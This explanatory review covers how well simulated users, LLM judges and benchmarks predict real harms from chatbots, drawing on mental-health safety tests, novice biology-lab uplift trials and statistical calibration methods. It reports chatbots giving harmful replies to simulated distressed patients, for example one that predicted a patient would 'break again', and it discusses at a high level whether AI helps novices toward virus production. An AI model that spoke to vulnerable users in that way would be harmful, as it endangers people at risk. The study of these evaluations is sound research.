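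SimAI's developers tested three chatbots in long conversations with 42 simulated users. GPT-4o was the riskiest and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between.

### What have the projects validated?

All four projects report some kind of validation, and SIM-VAIL's paper has "clinically validated" in its title. But clinicians may find a simulated user believable, or agree with the judge about a reply, even if the results don't predict what happens to patients.

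| Project | Realism of simulated users (out of 5) | Check on the judge | Test against human outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | 3.43 for presentation, 2.89 for communication | Agreement of 0.81 with clinicians' majority view | None |
| SIM-VAIL | 4.15, for single messages | Correlation of 0.49 with doctors | None |
| Steenstra and colleagues | 3.77 | 93% accuracy in classifying written crisis examples | None |
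| SimAI | 4.60 for authenticity | Scoring method taken from earlier work | None |

In SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors rated realism by judging whether they could picture a real person sending a particular message to a chatbot. A test could therefore get high realism ratings even if hardly any patient would send its messages.

SimAI has the highest rating. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each interviewed its simulated patients for 15 minutes, and one praised the short, exhausted answers of a severely depressed patient. But the model was first trained to converse on 423 transcripts in which one language model played the patient and another the therapist. The raters also behaved like therapists, so their ratings are weak evidence of how convincingly it plays someone typing to ChatGPT. VERA-MH warns of the same problem with its own ratings, because its clinicians know therapy sessions best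 and people are usually more direct with chatbots. It adds that nobody has settled what simulated conversations should be compared with to judge their realism.

Realism ratings also vary between studies of the same tool, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on a single score. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a small first check in which clinicians gave the simulated users an average of 4.1. The later ratings of 3.43 and 2.89 came from different conversations and questions, so they don't show that the simulated users got worse.

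Bentley and colleagues ran a more informative check, asking whether clinicians could recognise a persona's traits from the conversation alone. The clinicians' rating of suicide risk matched the persona 71.6% of the time, and in most mismatches the user seemed less at risk than intended. Their rating of how openly the user disclosed that risk matched only 36.5% of the time, about as often as random guessing among three levels would. The test therefore couldn't reliably show how chatbots treat the people who are hardest to help, those who hide their suicidal thoughts. VERA-MH's developers have since revised the simulation, so this result may not hold for the current version.

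Steenstra and colleagues checked their simulated patients by having them complete clinical questionnaires. The answers on hopelessness had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the level of hopelessness assigned to each patient. But the prompt included that level, so the result mainly shows that the model follows instructions.

### When judges and clinicians agree

The evidence for VERA-MH's judge is much better. In the first check, the judge matched a clinician's rating only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the aspect of safety, and it tended to be too lenient. The developers then replaced broad judgments with a sequence of narrow questions, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and trained the clinicians to use them. In the larger study, agreement among clinicians was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge's agreement with their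 majority view was 0.81.

This is good evidence that the judge applies the rules as Spring Health's clinicians do, but it is weaker evidence for the most dangerous replies. Depending on the model used as judge, it missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that clinicians had placed in the category with high potential for harm. When two clinicians disagreed, most often one chose that category and the other chose best practice.

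The ratings from SIM-VAIL's judge had a correlation of 0.49 with those of individual doctors, while the doctors' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with each other. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinical opinion. That is fair, but the standard is not demanding because the doctors agreed only weakly with each other. Only ten of the 27 doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. They also rated single exchanges, although SIM-VAIL is based on the theory that harm builds up over a conversation. Weilnhammer, who is a psychiatrist, rated 270 whole conversations and agreed with the judge much more closely, but he had helped design the test.

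Even perfect agreement with clinicians would only show that the judge shares their beliefs about what is harmful. Before CAST, cardiologists widely believed that suppressing extra heartbeats would protect patients. Clinicians have good reasons to think that a chatbot should ask about suicidal thoughts and offer a crisis line, but no one has shown that fewer users attempt suicide when they use chatbots with better VERA-MH scores.

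### The same advice for different people

A judge who sees only the conversation can miss a harm that depends on who the user is. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event, and it recommends a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues use this example in *Safe for Whom?* to introduce user-welfare safety, which is how safe advice is for a particular person who acts on it.

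GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money that anyone might ask. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. An LLM judge then scored each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with each client's profile.

| GPT-5's answers | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
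|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Money | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

The answers were the same in every column. For highly vulnerable users, the average rating fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe", and the other two chatbots showed the same pattern. In a second study, the researchers added personal details to the questions, using either those that users said they would disclose or those that professionals considered relevant to safety. Neither set of details fully closed the gap.

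Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate their judge against human ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A language model that reads about debt, illness and isolation might give almost any advice a lower score. But the anorexia example doesn't depend on the judge, and it shows that an evaluator needs information that isn't in the transcript.

Simulated users have an advantage here over logs of real conversations, because the evaluator wrote the persona and can give it to the judge. But ImpactBench's judge doesn't see the scenario, and VERA-MH's judge receives only the conversation and the scoring questions. An evaluator should also control what the simulated user reveals, because earlier comparisons with real conversations found that simulated users tend to disclose too much. This gives the chatbot a better chance to adapt its advice than it would have with a more guarded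 person.

### Simulated relapses and deaths

Steenstra and colleagues come closest to measuring outcomes, because their simulation includes the weeks between sessions. They compared several chatbots with an official self-help booklet about drinking, which the simulated patients read in instalments. Two of the chatbots had instructions to use motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons to change. They simulated 30 courses of treatment for each condition, each lasting up to four sessions.

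| Condition | Adverse outcomes | Suicides | Severe psychological crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no therapy instructions | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini, motivational interviewing | 262 | 1 | 2 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, motivational interviewing | 362 | 1 | 12 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

These numbers aren't believable as forecasts. Thirteen of 150 simulated patients died by suicide within about a month, including four of the 30 who only read a booklet. Real people in treatment for alcohol problems die at a far lower rate. The booklet group also had more than twice as many adverse outcomes as the group that used ordinary ChatGPT. The difference more likely arises because the model generates more misfortune for patients who only read than because a booklet is a poor substitute for conversation.

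Since the levels are so far off, the differences between chatbots also need checking against people. In the simulation, instructing ChatGPT to use motivational interviewing raised adverse outcomes by two-thirds. A developer who trusted this result would remove the instructions, even though the simulation had one suicide with them and three without, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers did show that they could detect an extremely bad therapist with their simulation. They instructed one chatbot to shame patients and tell them they would never change, and every simulated patient quit after the first session. But they also recorded fewer self-harm crises with this chatbot than with the others, probably because its patients left before they could express one. An evaluation that counted only crises during sessions would therefore have rated this chatbot among the safest.

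The transcripts are more useful than the outcome counts. In one, a simulated patient compared himself to a broken tool, and Character.AI's "Psychologist" took up the comparison and predicted that he would break again. The model playing the patient later generated his death by suicide as the outcome. Although the death is fictional, the chatbot did produce those replies, and a developer has good reason to fix them.

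### One test with real people

None of these projects compared simulated results with people's reactions. Ibrahim and colleagues did so for AnthroBench, their five-turn test of humanlike behaviour. In their trial of 1,101 adults, participants gave 4.0 out of 5 to the more humanlike version of Gemini and 3.25 to the less humanlike one. A randomly chosen person who rated the more humanlike version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who rated the other version about 71% of the time.

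The researchers also asked participants to describe the chatbot in a short paragraph and used software to measure how much the wording treated it as a person. The difference was in the same direction but much smaller. By the same calculation, the person from the first group would score higher only about 52% of the time.

The trial doesn't show that AnthroBench can predict the effect of an ordinary update. Its two prompts made the versions deliberately extreme, whereas the four commercial chatbots the researchers tested had similar profiles. Medical researchers validate a surrogate by plotting results across trials, and one comparison gives only one point on that graph. It can't show whether a small change in behaviour has a proportionally small effect or none at all. The prompts also changed many behaviours together, so the trial can't show which ones matter. A developer who made a chatbot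 claim fewer feelings but express more empathy couldn't predict the effect from this trial.

Suppose an update changes these behaviours by a tenth as much as the two prompts did, and the effect on people shrinks in proportion, to 0.075 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a trial would need about 2,800 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Filling in the graph with ordinary updates would therefore be expensive. It would be more practical to start with several versions deliberately modified to range from mildly to strongly humanlike.

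### Weeks of use

Seeing a chatbot as human may contribute to loneliness or dependence, but one conversation of 10 to 20 minutes can't show whether it does. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a longer trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

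The assigned conditions made little clear difference to loneliness or dependence. But people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. Participants chose how much to use it, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or whether lonely people used it more.

Five-turn simulations could have measured how warmly ChatGPT spoke in each condition, but not how much time people would choose to spend with it, which was the factor associated with worse outcomes. A simulated user starts a conversation when the software prompts it, and it has no real friendships that could suffer from heavy use. VERA-MH's conversations are longer, but each begins with no memory of earlier ones, so it can't detect a growing attachment either.

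Making the simulation longer wouldn't solve this by itself. Steenstra and colleagues simulated a month, but a language model made up everything that happened between sessions. To find out whether such a model can predict changes in wellbeing, researchers could simulate each condition of a human trial and publish the predictions before the trial ends. The trial's conditions would need to affect people differently, because in a trial like the ChatGPT one, a simulation that always predicted no effect would have looked fairly accurate.

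## Do benchmark scores predict what people can do with AI help?

Some harms depend on what a chatbot enables its user to do to other people. A developer may worry, for example, that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Developers can't let people try this, so they give the model a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and treat a high score as a warning. This automated test involves no user, not even a simulated one. Its score is a proxy for uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI help than without it.

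By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But a novice might not be able to use o3's knowledge to do laboratory work, just as a chatbot's good scores on medical exams did not mean that people could use it to work out what was wrong with them.

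### A trial in the laboratory

That summer Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a randomised trial (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had chosen these models for their scores on biology benchmarks and provided them without the usual safety filters.

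Participants worked on five tasks without human guidance, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three "core" tasks together modelled the process of making a virus, using low-risk materials. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from decided whether it met the criteria for success.

| Share who succeeded | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
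| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), and a one-sided test of whether AI helped gave P = 0.759. The interval is wide enough that AI could have cut people's chances of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled them.

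The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and its lead in growing cells came close to statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that lead was significant (80% against 62%, P = 0.025), though the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. In an analysis they had not planned, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95%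 credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. These steps are proxies for finishing, but leading on nearly all of them did not result in more people finishing. One likely reason is that finishing required success at every core task, so help with growing cells made no difference to someone who could not assemble the DNA.

### What forecasters expected

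Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The group included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast for all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
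| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would finish with AI. Four successes among 77 people give a confidence interval of about 2% to 13%, far below the forecast of 27%. But it is less clear that they overestimated AI's relative effect. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval for that ratio. Much of their error was in predicting how well novices would do without AI, which the METR researcher says had been a major point of disagreement.

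Parry and colleagues also asked how likely the harm itself was, defined as a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, the 65 people who answered again lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate rose to only 0.7%. These are opinions about a very rare event, but they show that uplift is itself a surrogate for harm. Most people who could make a virus would never want to release one, and an attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the trial supplied.

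### Four times as accurate on written questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found much more uplift. The researchers gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did coding tasks either with AI throughout or without it throughout.

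AI help raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which Zhang and colleagues misdescribe as being 4.16 times more accurate. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The study's main weakness is that only ten people did the written benchmarks. They answered many questions, so the study is more informative about those questions than about how much novices differ from one another.

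In the same study, the models' own scores were sometimes a poor guide to how well novices did with their help, even when both answered the same questions. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, but novices using them scored 25.3%. On a test about human pathogens, the scores were almost equal (41.1% and 41.3%). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models averaged 10.7% alone and novices with AI scored 27.8%. This last result is less reliable because a few participants found some of the questions posted online.

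### How can both studies be right?

The two studies measured different outcomes. In the written study, a participant could score a point by submitting the model's answer, and about 80% of those with AI asked a model for answers to key questions. In the laboratory, a participant with a correct answer still had to carry it out by hand, notice when something had gone wrong and ask a useful question about it. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows techniques that are hard to learn from text. Working scientists may have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the lab.

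Chance may also exaggerate the difference between the two studies. The lower end of Zhang and colleagues' interval is about a 2.4-fold rise in accuracy, which is just within the range from the pooled laboratory analysis.

A lack of manual skill does not fully explain the laboratory result, though. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. They focused on how people chose materials and a method for assembling DNA, which could be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested and used wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

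That is a success rate of 41% for the manual part, compared with 16% for the whole task. The 41% may overstate what better advice would have achieved, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Also, 18% of the internet group completed the same task without any AI advice. Still, the models' wrong advice probably caused some of the failures.

This is a problem for benchmarks, which are supposed to measure the quality of a model's advice. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on questions about assembling DNA. One explanation is that experts write benchmark questions in precise language and include the relevant facts, while novices often write vague or incomplete prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled such prompts much less well than 2026 models do. A benchmark can therefore overestimate uplift for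 the same reason that a simulated patient who describes every symptom clearly can.

Developers can make benchmarks more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark in November 2026 with 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. The company was concerned that existing benchmarks, which use images and charts selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Scores on the new benchmark may predict uplift better, but researchers would have to check them against results from people.

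### When newer models overtake a trial

The METR researcher says four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so the trial's 5.2% is not a safe estimate of what novices could do today. No one seems to have published a repeat with current models. The forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

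The trial is still useful for judging benchmarks. It gives one point on a graph of uplift against benchmark score, and that point stays valid after a better model is released. With enough such points, researchers could test for trial-level surrogacy, as they do with drugs. An old trial is misleading only if someone treats its result as a measurement of a new model, or assumes without checking that the new model follows the old relation between score and uplift.

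Benchmark scores could easily fail to predict what people can do with AI help, because success at a long task can rise much faster than the accuracy of each piece of advice. Suppose a novice needs ten correct pieces of advice in a row, and the model's errors are independent. A model that is right 80% of the time gets all ten right in 11% of attempts ($0.8^{10}$), while a model that is right 95% of the time does so in 60%. A 15-point rise in the benchmark score would then go with a 49-point rise in the chance of completing the task. Trials of weak models would show little uplift, so researchers could not use them to predict the later jump. Scores also cannot go above 100%, so once models get nearly everything right, their scores will be close even if one helps novices much more than another.

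The best way to test whether benchmark scores predict what people can do with AI help is to randomly assign people to models of different strength. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this. Participants had eight hours to make an AI-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Human results improved with the stronger model, but this was a small test of two models on one task, done entirely on a computer, where a model can do much of the work itself.

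A similar laboratory trial could include a 2025 model alongside current ones to distinguish improvements in the models from improvements in how people use them. If success rates rose only with the newer models, the models would be the likely cause, but if they also rose with the 2025 model, people had probably become better at using AI. People's skill may matter a good deal, since 40% of the AI group in 2025 never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although it is not known whether doing so would have helped.

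A METR researcher who worked on the Active Site trial proposes, in a post of personal lessons from it, running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use on every model between trials. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used biology benchmark. Finding staff was harder, because the trial needed four people for more than a year. The researcher adds that most of the costs are fixed, so testing another model is straightforward once participants are in place. But each model needs enough users, and if only one in 15 succeeds, comparing several models would take many hundreds of people.

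The proposal also depends on developers being able to correct a mistake. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts if a trial later finds dangerous uplift, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Trials of novices leave out trained scientists, who may be more likely to succeed with AI help. The researcher who proposed regular trials expects them to be substantially harder to run with expert teams, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

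## Can human data correct a biased simulation?

If a simulation exaggerated every effect threefold, an evaluator who knew this could divide its results by three. But the evaluator would first have to measure the error against human data and have some reason to expect the same error in the next test. Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways researchers combine simulated and human results. Researchers may check a simulator against people in existing studies and then trust it in new ones, use it only to choose which studies to run on people, or correct its results statistically with human data.

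### Why past accuracy does not rule out bias

Some researchers have argued that because language models play trust games much as people do, they can be used to study human trust in general. Others would go further and simulate people from the past, or new versions of ethically fraught experiments such as the Stanford prison experiment. An evaluator reasons the same way when one successful comparison with people leads them to use simulated users to test for a harm that nobody has measured.

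Hullman and colleagues argue that success in the earlier comparison cannot rule out bias in the new one. Let $e$ be the error for one person, the simulated outcome minus the real one. In a comparison of two chatbot versions,

$$\text{simulated effect}-\text{human effect}=E[e\mid\text{new version}]-E[e\mid\text{old version}]$$

The simulated effect is right only if the average error is the same for both versions. Suppose simulated users rate their dependence on the chatbot 0.1 points too high with the old version and 0.1 points too low with the new one. These errors are small on a five-point scale, and they average zero across the two versions. But if the new version raises real users' dependence by 0.1 points, the simulation will show a fall of 0.1 points. Simulating more users would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

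Errors like this can make estimates very unreliable even when a model is usually right. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. A regression using those labels gave an estimate biased by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

An evaluator would need human results from a new study to show that the errors do not differ between versions in it, and with those results would have little need for the simulation. The earlier comparison may also overstate the model's accuracy if the studies were in its training data. Of the 53 comparisons that Hullman and colleagues draw on, only the one by Hewitt and colleagues also tested models on new scenarios.

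Hullman and colleagues also describe what is probably the best reply, from work by Benjamin Manning and John Horton. A researcher can define the whole set of scenarios in advance, such as every combination of player numbers and budgets in an economic game, and run a random sample of them with people. The researcher uses part of the sample to choose the best prompt and the rest to measure the simulation's accuracy. Because the sample is random, the measured accuracy applies to the whole set, within a calculable margin of error, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios.

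An evaluator could do the same with treatment effects. The evaluator would list 500 possible changes to a chatbot's instructions, test a random 50 on people, and use the results to estimate how far simulated effects typically are from human ones across the list. Knowing the typical error may be enough to make a decision, even though any particular simulated effect could still be wrong. But the estimate applies only to the changes on the list and does not cover next year's model.

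Supporters of simulation also recognise that a model's success at one task does not show that it will succeed at another. *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) proposes guidelines for deciding when a model has succeeded or failed at a particular task and what researchers may infer from that.

### Using simulation to choose human studies

A simulation does less damage if every conclusion still comes from people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a way to improve a questionnaire before anyone answers it. The researchers read the simulated participants' reasoning to see whether different demographic groups would interpret a question the same way. If the simulation is wrong, they may change a question needlessly, but they do not report a false finding about people.

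Researchers also use simulations to search for effects worth testing. Hullman and colleagues describe four simulated experiments, on situations such as bargaining over a mug, that correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects. The two failures were among the smaller effects, which matters because many effects in social science are small, and the effects of most chatbot updates probably are too.

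When the aim is to find harm, choosing studies this way can let harmful changes go unnoticed. Suppose 5 of 50 planned changes to a chatbot are harmful, and a simulation flags 10 changes, including 3 of the harmful ones. Tests on people confirm those 3, but the other 2 reach the public untested, and the company would have no record of the mistake. If the company also tested 10 of the 40 unflagged changes at random, it would have a 44% chance of including at least one of the 2. Repeating such tests over several rounds would help the company estimate how much harm the simulation misses. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report how they used simulations to choose their studies, along with the human results, so that others can learn how far to trust simulated rankings.

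### Learning a correction from earlier experiments

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Joel Persson and two colleagues at Spotify work out when a correction learned from past human experiments gives the right answer in a new simulated experiment. Let $W$ be the version a user receives (0 for old, 1 for new), $X$ the user's traits, $Y$ the human outcome and $Y^*$ the simulated outcome. Learning the correction requires all four for each person in the past experiments. The company randomly assigned people to versions and recorded what they did, and a model simulated someone with the same traits using the same version.

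The method rests on surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy is Prentice's capture criterion for people with the same traits, with a simulated outcome in place of a biomarker. For an average effect, it is enough that

$$E[Y\mid W,X,Y^*]=E[Y\mid X,Y^*]$$

Comparability means that this relation between simulated and human outcomes is the same in the new test as in the past experiments. The researchers estimate the relation from the past human data and call it the calibration function:

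$$\mu(x,y^*)=E[Y\mid X=x,\;Y^*=y^*]$$

If both conditions hold, the human treatment effect $\tau$ is

$$\tau=E[\mu(X,Y^*)\mid W=1]-E[\mu(X,Y^*)\mid W=0]$$

where both averages are over simulated users in the new test. The evaluator replaces each simulated outcome with the average human outcome that went with it in the past, then compares the two versions as usual.

To see why this works, start with the average human outcome under version $w$:

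$$E[Y\mid W=w]=E\big[\,E[Y\mid X,Y^*,W=w]\;\big|\;W=w\big]=E[\mu(X,Y^*)\mid W=w]$$

The first equality is always true, because an overall average is the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. Surrogacy removes $W$ from the inner average, so one calibration function works for both versions. Comparability lets the evaluator use the function learned from past data. The evaluator can then compute the rest from simulated users alone, provided they have the same mix of traits as the real ones and come from the same model, prompt and settings as before.

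The simulation does not have to be realistic. Suppose that in past experiments, 40% of people followed a chatbot's advice when their simulated counterparts followed it, and 10% followed it when their counterparts did not. In a new test, 50% of simulated users follow the advice of the chatbot's old version and 80% follow the new version's.

| Share who follow the advice | Old version | New version | Effect |
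|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| People, according to the correction | 25% | 34% | 9 points |
| People, if the new version also wins their trust in a way the simulation misses | 25% | 50% | 25 points |

The correction reduces the estimated effect from 30 points to 9. If surrogacy and comparability hold, 9 is right despite the simulation's exaggeration. In the last row, they fail because the new version remembers earlier conversations, so people trust it more. Among people whose simulated counterparts follow its advice, 60% now follow it too, instead of 40%. The true effect is then 25 points, so the corrected estimate is off by 16 points and the uncorrected one by only 5.

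### Repeated draws and a test that can fail

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and this randomness flattens the relation between simulated and human outcomes, as noise does across drug trials. If $V$ is the variance of the model's average answer among users with the same traits, $\sigma^2$ the variance of its random variation around that average, and $K$ the number of answers the evaluator averages for each user, then with a linear correction the estimated effect is on average the true effect multiplied by

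$$R_K=\frac{V}{V+\sigma^2/K}$$

With $V=1$ and $\sigma^2=4$, a single answer recovers 20% of the effect and an average of ten recovers 71%. In one of Persson and colleagues' simulations, with a true effect of 0.30 and a lot of noise, the estimate was about 0.02 with one draw and 0.28 with 200. Extra draws are easy to generate, but they remove only randomness. If the model never simulates a user who becomes attached to the chatbot, more draws will not fix that omission.

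Evaluators can also test surrogacy on past data. They learn the calibration function from part of the human data and use it to predict each version's average outcome in the rest. If the predictions miss by more than chance would explain, and the method was flexible enough to learn the true relation, surrogacy has failed. Passing the test does not establish surrogacy for a version outside the data. Persson and colleagues demonstrate this by applying a correction learned from two old treatments to a third, which also affected people in a way the simulated outcome did not capture. The estimate was 0.14 below the true effect of 0.72. The demonstration is imperfect, though, because the same correction also overestimated the effect of the old treatments by 0.12, when their true effect was only 0.30.

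### A test on headlines

Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded how many clicked. Persson and colleagues used 417 of these experiments, in which one headline was a question and the other was not. For each headline, GPT-4o mini made ten predictions of a typical reader's click rate, which the researchers averaged. They then corrected the predictions with human click data from other Upworthy experiments, using either linear regression or one of two machine-learning methods that can learn more complicated relationships.

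| Estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect | Gap from the human effect, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human clicks | −0.116 | | |
| Uncorrected predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear correction | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

The uncorrected predictions had the right direction but were much too small, and the linear correction barely helped. Persson and colleagues conclude that the flexible methods closed the gap, but they found only that the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Both estimates were still about a third smaller than the human effect, and the data are too noisy to show whether that shortfall is real.

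The linear correction also failed the surrogacy test, though the flexible methods passed. When the researchers learned the linear correction from the earlier experiments and applied it to the latest ones, its predicted click rates were too low by about 0.2 percentage points, or 3.8 standard errors. Because they split the data by date, changes in readers' habits may have contributed to this failure, which would be a problem with comparability rather than surrogacy.

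GPT-4o mini underestimated the effect of a question, whereas GPT-4 had overestimated effects in Hewitt and colleagues' survey experiments. An evaluator therefore cannot apply a correction from one kind of study to another, since even its direction may be wrong.

### Why a new kind of treatment is different

The last two rows of the advice example have the same past experiments, calibration function and simulated results, but the human effect is 9 points in one and 25 in the other. No analysis of the shared data can tell the two cases apart, and an evaluator has nothing else to observe without testing the version with memory on people.

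The more a new version resembles earlier ones, the more reasonable it is to assume that it has no such hidden effect. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a plain-language account of the research, calls the headlines a near-ideal case. The treatments were similar short texts, the outcome was a click, and language models are trained on a lot of text about what makes a headline engaging. The company also had thousands of past experiments of a single type, and few product teams have that. The account adds that a correction may stop working within months if the provider updates the language model, so someone has to keep collecting human data to renew the correction.

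Training the simulator on past experiments that record which version each person used should make surrogacy more plausible for similar changes. Training it on ordinary usage logs is less promising, because the simulator may learn how people usually behave without learning how they respond to a change.

Persson and colleagues also derive a limit on the error that arises when the new simulated cases differ from the old ones. If outcomes lie between $-B$ and $B$, this error is at most $2B(\text{TV}_0+\text{TV}_1)$, where each TV is the total variation distance between old and new cases for one version. The limit is guaranteed to hold, but it is often too loose to be useful. For the early and late headlines, it came to about 3.3, although no effect on a click rate can exceed 1, and the error they observed was thousands of times smaller than the limit.

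Slow harms require another assumption, that people's immediate reactions are a good surrogate for the later harm. Without it, even a perfect correction for what people do in a first conversation would not show who is dependent on the chatbot six months later.

### Correcting a simulation within the same study

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures errors in the new study rather than assuming that old errors carry over. Dean and colleagues recommend it for medical AI when researchers cannot justify treating a prediction as a surrogate.

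The researcher simulates a large number $N$ of cases. For a smaller number $n$, the researcher also observes the human outcome, so each of these cases has both a simulated result $f_i$ and a real one $Y_i$. The corrected average is

$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j}_{\text{simulated average}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)}_{\text{average error in the paired cases}}$$

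where $\tilde f_j$ are the simulated results without a human counterpart. Suppose an evaluator scores dependence on a chatbot from 0 to 1, and the average over 10,000 simulated users is 0.30. In 200 paired cases, people average 0.42 and their simulated counterparts 0.28. The simulation is therefore too low by 0.14, and the corrected estimate is $0.30+0.14=0.44$.

The estimate is higher than 0.42, the average for the 200 real people, because their simulated counterparts scored 0.28, slightly below the 0.30 for simulated users in general. This suggests that the 200 happened to be slightly less prone to dependence, and the method adjusts for that. If the simulation were worthless, the adjustment would add noise but no bias, because the expected value of $f$ cancels out, leaving the expected value of $Y$.

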